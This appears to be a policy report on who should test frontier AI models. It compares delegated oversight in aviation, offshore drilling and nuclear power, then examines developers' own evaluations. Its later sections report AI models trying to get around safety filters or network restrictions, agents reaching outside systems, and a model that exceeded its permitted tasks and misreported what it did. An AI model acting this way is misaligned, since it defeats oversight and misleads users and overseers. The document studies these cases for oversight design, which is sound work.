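A security agency can also fall behind. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages nuclear weapons for the US Energy Department, was a leading customer for the world's most powerful computers for 30 years. Its head, Brandon Williams, says in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that industry now invests far more in AI and the government "can no longer set the pace". Moving oversight to an agency with more classified information and a bigger budget may only delay the problem.

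### Mission drift and regulatory capture

Oversight can also weaken while the work stays in the same agency, through mission drift, in which an organisation's actual work gradually moves away from its original purpose. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) explains how this can happen without laziness or corruption. Governments give most agencies several goals, some of which conflict, and an agency tends to neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it gets in the way of one that is easy to measure.

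Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which has to supply timber and protect soil, water and wildlife. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first. It is easier to count the timber that leaves a forest than to measure the damage the logging did.

An AI testing institute has a similar problem. It can count the models it has tested and the days it spent testing them, but not the dangers it missed. Longer tests might find more dangers, but they would reduce the number of models tested and could annoy developers waiting to release. On Biber's account, managers under pressure to show results would come to prefer short tests, even if no company had asked for them.

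Drift differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over an agency that the agency serves the industry instead of the public. Drift can favour any goal that is easy to measure, including a military one, and Biber stresses that it can occur without capture. Rules that stop officials from taking jobs at the companies they oversee may limit capture but would do little about drift.

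The two are hard to tell apart in an institute that, like UK AISI, depends on developers' goodwill, because keeping access is a goal that managers can easily measure. An outsider might suspect capture in an institute that has grown too gentle, even if no company had pressured it. Giving the institute a legal right of access could help separate the two explanations. If it then became tougher, its earlier gentleness probably came from the need to keep its access. If it stayed just as gentle, capture would be a better explanation.

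To counter drift, Biber suggests dividing the goals between agencies or having one agency check another. If the checking agency can only comment, the other can ignore it. The power to block decisions works better, but it brings delay and lawsuits. The consultation in EO 14409 is closer to the comment-only version, because the NSA's director has to hear from civilian officials but does not need their agreement.

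### A test for who should evaluate

Stein and colleagues set out three steps for deciding whether a public or private body should do an audit, a term they use to include evaluations. They based the steps on nine existing oversight systems, eight American and one European, in areas such as aviation, medical software, company accounts and nuclear plant cybersecurity.

They first ask how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is great, the risk is poorly understood, the developer's claims are expensive to check, or the information is sensitive. A critical audit needs an auditor independent of the company, which means a public body or an expert it appoints.

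The next step is to consider efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to do the work or could acquire them at reasonable cost. Private auditors may be the better choice if there are many audits and they involve little sensitive information. The last step is to match an auditor to each stage of the task: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in frontier AI tests that concern critical risks and need deep access to the model. They would leave audits of a company's management and security, along with simple benchmarks, to private auditors under public supervision.

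The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Stein and colleagues rated each industry from one (low) to three (high) on up to seven factors. Computer security at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices each averaged 1.43. Public bodies did more of the oversight in industries with high scores. AI's score could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom of that range is closer to accounting than to aviation, and the top is above nuclear plants, so the score alone does not settle who should test AI.

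Stein and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked. They assumed that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, and they acknowledge that politics helped shape these systems, as did which department happened to have the skills. If politics put public inspectors in one industry and private auditors in another, a rule drawn from those industries may reproduce old political decisions instead of showing what is effective.

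Stein and colleagues' staffing estimates are rougher still. They scaled the number of government staff who work on audits in each industry to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The 40 people who work on nuclear plants scale to 1,250 to 2,000, and the 1,200 who work on medical devices scale to 100 to 200. They conclude that a public body in a place the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people. UK AISI already has about that many, in a smaller country, while CAISI has far fewer.

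### Four risks and who tests them

Stein and colleagues did not rate the separate dangers of AI, but their questions can be put to each one.

| Risk | Why it is critical | Suitable evaluator under the three steps | Who tests it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Great harm; results can reveal how to attack | A public body for deep tests, private evaluators for standard ones | Developers, private evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI; the NSA judges the classified threshold |
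| Nuclear weapons | Great harm; some tests need secret data | A public body with security clearance | Developers and the NNSA |
| Biological weapons | Great harm; sensitive results; costly trials | A public body with biologists, or experts it appoints | Developers and UK AISI; the EU AI Office seeks contractors |
| Loss of human control | Possibly the greatest harm; no agreed measure | A public body, or experts it appoints | Mostly developers; UK AISI in part; outsiders by invitation |

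Current practice matches the framework best for nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing an Anthropic model in April 2024, which the company believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic reports that after a year of tests, the agency gave it a set of warning signs to help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. A private evaluator could not have supplied signs that draw on secret weapons knowledge. The NNSA belongs to a civilian department but has the knowledge of a defence body, so it does not fit neatly into either category.

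The public body that evaluates AI for biological weapons risks is often British, even when the company is American. According to CyberScoop, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025, and OpenAI gave it models without any guardrails and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. Stein and colleagues recommend this kind of deep access, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. In the United States, the classified tests under EO 14409 cover only cyber capabilities, so they do not address biological weapons.

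Loss of control is the area where practice differs most from the framework. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Checking is also expensive because people have to read the transcripts. The uncertainty and possible harm are both reasons to have an independent public evaluator. Yet developers do most of the testing, and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited the outside investigators and set the terms of their work.

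In the United States, security agencies test for the dangers the state holds secrets about, and developers do most of the testing for the danger that is least understood. Secrecy seems to influence who evaluates a risk more than uncertainty or possible harm does. Four risks in one country are too few to establish this. Britain, by contrast, has a single civilian institute that works on cyber, biological and control risks with help from its intelligence services.

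The framework also does not help decide whether the NSA or CAISI should run a cyber test. Stein and colleagues studied civilian oversight and compared public bodies with private ones. Both agencies are public, so either would satisfy the three steps.

### Shortage or political choice?

The rival explanation is that governments choose evaluators for political reasons. *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay by Leicht, argues that states have always taken control of technologies that threaten their authority, including missiles and supercomputers, and will do the same with AI. Leicht sees American officials moving control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, although he thinks the officials are mostly improvising and often half-reverse their decisions. On this view, the security agencies would want the work even if CAISI had an ample budget. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI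 Governance*, a May 2026 commentary by Zvi, describes the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies as fighting over who should be in charge.

A political decision can also stop an evaluator that is able to do the work. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump told federal agencies in 2026 to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and that the Energy Department began to review its contracts with the company. The review put the nuclear testing partnership in doubt, although the NNSA still had its experts and its secrets.

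An agency may also lack capacity because the government has chosen not to act. Few agencies can do a new kind of work before a government decides to pay for it. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, contrast Washington's response to AI with its response to nuclear weapons, for which it created new institutions such as the Atomic Energy Commission.

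Access to classified knowledge is harder to assign to one explanation or the other. A defence body's classified knowledge is an advantage in a cyber or nuclear test, and a civilian agency cannot acquire it quickly. But the government decides who receives a security clearance, and CAISI's agreements already allow for classified testing. The need for classified knowledge is a stronger reason for the NSA to take part in a test than for its director to make the final decision.

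Secrecy may also appeal to officials for its own sake. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. If officials only needed to protect sensitive knowledge, they could classify that part of the results and publish the rest. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a reported ban on CAISI's public reports. Lack of capacity cannot explain the ban, because CAISI had already shown that it could publish them. Officials may still have had a security reason, such as a fear that the reports would help attackers choose a model.

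Several kinds of evidence would help separate the two explanations. If a shortage drives the move, an agency should lose only the tasks it cannot do, and officials' internal papers should mention missing clearances, staff or equipment. There should also be some sign that officials considered supplying these before turning to another body. If politics drives the move, the agency should lose tasks it was already doing well, and the papers should focus more on who reports to whom.

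A body that has run the tests for three years will be better at them than one that has not, whatever the reason it was first chosen. The NSA's skill in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence of why the president chose it in 2026. Comparing the NSA with CAISI just before the order would be more useful, but even then, a government that had kept CAISI's budget small could cite the resulting weakness as its reason for choosing another agency.

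Congress could provide a better test by giving CAISI the $27 million the president has requested for it and the clearances and computing it needs for cyber work. If the administration then let CAISI help judge which models pass the threshold, lack of capacity would look like the main reason for the present arrangement. If NIST still had only a consulting role even though CAISI could do the work, political choice would be the more likely explanation.

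## What happened when other regulators relied on industry?

American regulators relied on companies for technical work long before anyone tested an AI model. In aviation and offshore drilling, that reliance ended in disasters that official investigators examined in detail. In nuclear power, an industry body also inspects plants, but it works under a regulator that can shut the plants down.

### Aviation: company employees who work for the regulator

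The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of a new American airliner before any airline can fly it. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates some of the work. *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell* traces delegation in some form to the 1920s, decades before Congress created the FAA in 1958. Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, defended the system to senators in March 2019. He said that without delegation the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, and that Europe's regulator relied on delegation even more (AIN, 2019).

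The current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), began in 2005. The FAA authorises a manufacturer to act on its behalf, and the manufacturer chooses employees to check its designs against the FAA's rules. The company still pays and manages these authorised representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of them when it developed the 737 MAX, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

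Before ODA, the FAA appointed such people individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed them, and Boeing managers and advisers passed their questions on to the FAA. As a result, the FAA's specialists had fewer inquiries to answer but were also less likely to hear about a problem.

The FAA still decided which tasks to delegate and could keep any of them. It was supposed to keep those that involved new or safety-critical designs. But the office that oversaw Boeing had only 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, or about one employee for every 33 representatives and one engineer for every 62. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the office had two technical employees for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of whom were new to the work.

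In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, raising Boeing's share from 32 to 87 per cent.

The fullest account of these events is the House Transportation Committee report, which came from the committee's Democratic staff. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's emails and records, and the inspector general and the international panel reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight.

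### How MCAS got through

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

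In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test internally but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required it to.

The following June, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing denies that it hid MCAS, and says it repeatedly identified the system to regulators by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS, but argues that the description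 drew attention away from how much it differed from speed trim.

The original version of MCAS activated only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request did.

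The FAA initially kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. When it rejected the other in January 2017 because some information needed correcting, it also gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane that March. During certification, officials had written 88 "issue papers" about particular features of the plane, but none was specifically about MCAS.

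In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The inspector general's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so stricter compliance with that process would not have been enough.

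### Was the FAA short of people?

A shortage of staff explains part of this. The international panel doubted that 24 engineers could do the work the FAA had kept and also supervise Boeing. In 2015, the inspector general had found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to decide how many overseers it needed, and that its checks often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors.

But to examine the two safety analyses it had originally kept for itself, the FAA needed only a few engineers who understood how MCAS worked and knew that Boeing had changed it, not 10,000 more people. The panel thought that such engineers would probably have asked for an issue paper, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The panel made that judgement after two crashes, when everyone knew which part of the plane to look at. Still, Elwell's estimate is for ending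 delegation altogether, so it is a poor guide to what the FAA would need to keep only the most dangerous tasks.

Some of Boeing's representatives saw the danger. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, which is what happened in both crashes. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but Boeing did not properly address them and the representative did not tell the FAA. Some of the failures to inform the FAA did not break its rules. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

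The FAA's own managers also sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Hiring more experts would have made little difference in those disputes, because managers overruled the ones the FAA already had. In a 2020 survey, 56 per cent of the FAA's certification staff said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

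The committee calls this regulatory capture. Mission drift may also have contributed. A month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors warned that its Boeing office was focusing on the company's certification needs and putting few resources into oversight. An office can count the certificates it helped complete much more easily than the design flaws it missed.

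### What changed at Boeing and the FAA

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve each authorised representative and manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also penalises company supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work. Before delegating certain safety assessments, the FAA must check their assumptions about how pilots will behave. These measures address much of what went wrong with MCAS, including the simulator test that Boeing had no duty to report.

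The law kept delegation in place. Two months later the inspector general made 14 recommendations for further changes. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the inspector general thought the FAA's reforms so far had not gone far enough. Having the regulator run a test itself does not guarantee independence. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

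The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying that each finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. It stopped letting Boeing issue these airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

FAA officials tried to return the task to Boeing in 2023, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. The travel blog says the inspector general found no objective criteria behind the plan, and that the decision on the 787 relied on only three inspections. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024.

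The FAA gathered better evidence for its next attempt at delegation. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months the two found comparable production quality, according to the FAA (2026), so the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects and audits the factories, and it has renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority until 2028.

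Alternating the weeks was a sensible way to compare company and government inspectors, because both checked the same models from the same production lines. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so it had good reason to be careful. The comparison also covered only finished planes, so it cannot show whether Boeing's representatives would now tell the FAA about a flaw in new flight software, which is where delegation failed on the MAX.

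### Offshore drilling: decisions left to the companies

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department set up in 1982, was responsible for both the safety of offshore drilling and the money the government earned from it. The agency collected more revenue when companies drilled more. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the national commission that President Obama created after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which found that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

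The industry moved into deeper water much faster than the agency grew. The number of producing wells in the Gulf of Mexico in water deeper than 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. MMS had about 60 inspectors for the whole Gulf in 2010, or about one for every ten deepwater wells, and they also had to cover older installations in shallow water.

The inspectors were short of knowledge as well as time. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes a paper by the commission's staff that criticised the inspectors' outdated training and closeness to the industry. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said that regulators had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology.

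Unlike the FAA, MMS did not appoint company employees to act on its behalf. It often wrote no rule, which left the decision to the driller, and it based many of the rules it did write on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered the institute a compromised source of safety standards because it also lobbied for the industry and often opposed stricter regulation.

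Before a crew leaves a well, it lowers the pressure inside to see whether oil or gas leaks in, which would show that the seal at the bottom has failed. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reproduces the commission's finding that MMS neither required this negative-pressure test nor set out how to do it. The agency also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement that seals a well.

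MMS could still inspect rigs, and it had to approve drilling plans and later changes to them. It approved several changes to the design of BP's Macondo well, including some that congressional investigators thought might have made a blowout more likely. The agency could have refused these changes, but an official who can't tell whether a change is dangerous has little basis for refusing it. Inspectors also could not enforce a test that no rule required.

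On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon misread a negative-pressure test on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated blamed poor management by the companies and found that the government had failed to provide the oversight that might have prevented the disaster.

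The commission also blamed presidents and Congress for failing to give MMS the staff, expertise and political independence to use its powers. MMS lacked capacity largely because politicians had allowed it to, and some of them wanted the revenue.

The Interior Department ordered the break-up of MMS on 19 May 2010, less than a month after the explosion. It moved revenue collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue, as the OCS Safety Oversight Board describes. A temporary bureau did the remaining work until October 2011, when the department split that work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

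Separating revenue collection from safety regulation removed the conflict of interest the commission had criticised, but it did not give the inspectors new skills. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau's later restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

### Nuclear power: industry inspectors beneath a regulator

In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people who ran it. Later that year the companies that operated America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards in their plants.

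INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other power companies, watches how employees operate and maintain the plant, and INPO then grades the plant. The chief executives of the other companies learn the grade, which can embarrass a poor performer. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades, so a bad one can cost the company money.

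The NRC continued to license reactors, write the rules and keep its own inspectors at the plants, rather than handing this work over to INPO. It could also order a plant to close, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change enough. After the shutdown, INPO pressed the company's board to act, and the company's top executives left. The plant did not restart until 1989.

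Nuclear companies had a strong reason to make INPO work, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, recommended that the oil industry create a similar safety institute, though only as a supplement to government oversight. The commission recognised that this would be harder for oil companies, which are more varied and worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors.

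Outsiders can't easily check how well INPO works, because it keeps its plant reports confidential. American reactors have not had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, but INPO was only one of many changes after that accident. The NRC also tightened its rules, and operators trained their staff better.

The system also came close to a serious failure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. A few months earlier, NRC staff had considered ordering the plant to shut down early for an inspection, but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision.

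### What separates the cases

| | Aircraft certification | Offshore drilling | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the industry's checking | The manufacturer's own employees | The driller, often by its own rules | INPO staff and employees of other power companies |
| Relation to the regulator's work | Replaced much of it | Filled gaps in the rules | Came on top of it |
| How the regulator learned of problems | Mostly through the manufacturer | Company plans and rig visits | Its own inspectors at every plant, as well as the companies |
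| What the regulator could do | Refuse a certificate or ground a plane | Refuse a drilling plan or stop work | Refuse a licence or close a plant |

All three regulators had the legal power to stop the dangerous activity, so legal power does not explain the difference. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, and MMS could have rejected the changes to the Macondo well, but neither understood the danger well enough to act. The NRC had a better chance of recognizing danger because it kept its own inspectors in the plants, where they could see problems that a company had not reported. Even so, Davis-Besse shows that a regulator with both knowledge and power may hesitate when closing a plant would be expensive.

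The EU AI Office has strong legal powers but few specialists, and in this respect it is more like the FAA and MMS than the NRC.

Industry inspectors' incentives also depend on whose work they are judging. A Boeing representative who raised a problem could delay a project that their own managers wanted to finish. An engineer on an INPO team judged another company's plant, and an accident there could have harmed the engineer's employer too. INPO's inspectors still belonged to the industry, but they had more reason to be strict than Boeing's.

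### How much three cases can prove

Delegation in aviation and offshore drilling is well documented because it went badly wrong. Investigators rarely spend 18 months and read hundreds of thousands of pages studying delegation that has not led to a disaster. Relying on these cases may make delegation look more dangerous than it is. The nuclear case has the opposite bias, since people usually cite INPO as a success.

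Aviation's wider safety record is much better than the MAX suggests. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did most of the certification work. Pilots, air traffic controllers and better technology also contributed, so this record does not show that delegation made flying safe, but it would be hard to explain if delegation were always reckless.

The industries also differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the inspection system mattered. The United States has around a hundred reactors, which stay in one place and change slowly, so the NRC can post inspectors at every site. Deepwater drilling spread quickly and used new methods. A regulator with the NRC's approach might have done no better in the Gulf if its inspectors had not understood those methods.

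The three cases therefore can't show how often reliance on industry leads to disaster, or whether government inspectors would have done better overall, but they are good evidence of how that reliance can fail. In Boeing's emails and the FAA's records, readers can follow the warnings about MCAS from the engineers who raised them to the point inside the company where they stopped. For MMS, the missing rules are a matter of public record. In both industries, the regulator remained legally responsible for safety after losing the ability to judge the companies' work.

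## What do AI developers check for themselves?

An American AI company can release a model once it judges the model safe enough under rules it wrote itself. It does not need government certification, whereas Boeing needed the FAA to certify the 737 MAX before it could sell the plane.

### How a developer's safety framework works

AI companies set their own safety rules in documents called safety frameworks. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the RSP, Anthropic defines certain dangerous abilities, tests its models for them and adds protections when it thinks a model may have one. It publishes a system card with each new model and, less often, a Risk Report that covers all its models and their safeguards.

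Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes how the company tests its models. Staff test several versions of a model during training. They base their final decision on how the version meant for release performs and on the trend across earlier versions. They use automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and attempts by outside experts to draw harmful answers out of it. Anthropic may skip the most laborious tests if a model doesn't advance the frontier.

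Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons leave a lot to judgement. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon. Neither definition includes a test score, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. It therefore treats its recent models as if they had, and protects them with filters, a bug bounty and security against theft.

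Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 had not reached CB-2. In automated tests the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, sometimes slightly better, but other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. Anthropic had not placed Mythos 5 at CB-2 either. In September it made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from the newer Mythos 5.1. Comparing models saves work, but if Anthropic was wrong about a Mythos model, it was probably also wrong about the models it judged by that comparison.

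Anthropic sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework explains how it meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, but the RSP is company policy, which Anthropic can rewrite.

### Why the work stays with developers

Evaluating frontier models falls to developers by default, largely because they have the models before anyone else. Anthropic can test a model while it is still training and use it internally long before customers see it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that finished training between July and October 2026, which Anthropic was using in its own research but had not released. If one of them had been dangerous, Anthropic's employees would have been the first people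 able to notice.

Developers also have logs of real conversations, and only they have enough of them to find very rare behaviour. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored. An outside tester who collected 1,000 similar responses would probably see no such attempt.

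Developers also have far more computing power than any public institute, and they can pay the specialists that CAISI and the EU AI Office struggle to hire.

### Who confirmed the findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two outside organisations that tested the model before its release, Frontier Design and METR. But most of the conclusions in the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) rest on Anthropic's own work.

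| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | Evidence cited in the summary | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Its own evaluations | None cited |
| Speeding up AI research | Far from replacing its researchers; no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI | Its own measures and outside tests | Partial, from METR |
| Catastrophic harm from a misaligned model | Low risk | Its own Risk Report of August 2026 | METR did not assess this |
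| Cyberattack | At least as capable as Mythos 5.1 on every test reported, but no sign of new kinds of attack | Its own evaluations | None cited |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No critical jailbreak found | Its own assessment | None cited |
| Harmful requests from users | Broadly comparable to Opus 5 | Its own standard evaluations | None cited |

Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that it ran most of the evaluations itself. Executive summaries can omit outside tests, however. The one in this card, for example, mentions UK AISI's cyber tests but not its alignment tests, which appear in a later section.

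The outside evidence on AI research is also narrower than the summary suggests. Anthropic reports that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its conclusion. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that studies what AI models can do, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It looked for signs that the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, or that AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR worked unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

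The announcement's evidence on alignment comes from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which tests the model in thousands of simulated situations. Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far. Anthropic designed and ran the audit, so the result depends on how well the situations it chose represent those in which a model would cause harm.

Anthropic has become less confident about alignment in general. In July it rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low", but by September, following the August Risk Report, its overall rating was "low". Between those ratings, it disclosed that Claude models had reached real outside systems during tests. The less favorable rating suggests that the company's assessments aren't meant only to reassure people.

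### How the finding on AI research changed in six weeks

In November METR published a much deeper study of the same question. It had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

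Anthropic had concluded in September that there was no sustained doubling *because of AI*, so the two findings can both be true. If development is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. METR's upper estimate would give a figure of 2.6, and its lower estimate 1.24. METR's central estimate therefore falls just short of the doubling Anthropic was looking for, but the range extends well past it.

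Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR staff member Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where the company stands against its RSP, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

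Part of the change since September came from looking at more models. Zvi reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card put the pace at at least 1.5 times the earlier one. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, which METR said was higher than Haiku's because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. System cards accompany releases, so they are a poor way to learn about risks from models that a company keeps internal.

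Even METR's study depended on the developer. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which METR warned could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That concern is reasonable, but a government evaluator could have seen the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

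### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

The best evidence that self-regulation can restrain a company comes from OpenAI. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in those respects.

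Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had been working to reduce "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. The company seems to have faced a trade-off, because a more persistent model finishes more work but may also continue when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, a major decision that must have been costly, but it never had to show anyone outside the company what standard it applied. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which press reports did not identify. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would also have withheld another model with the same results.

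Customers would also have noticed these faults. Companies don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve the model. The commercial reason would be weaker for a model that pleased its customers but made it slightly easier for a stranger to build a biological weapon. The shelving is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that is unreliable for its users, but weaker evidence that it will hold back one that mainly endangers other people.

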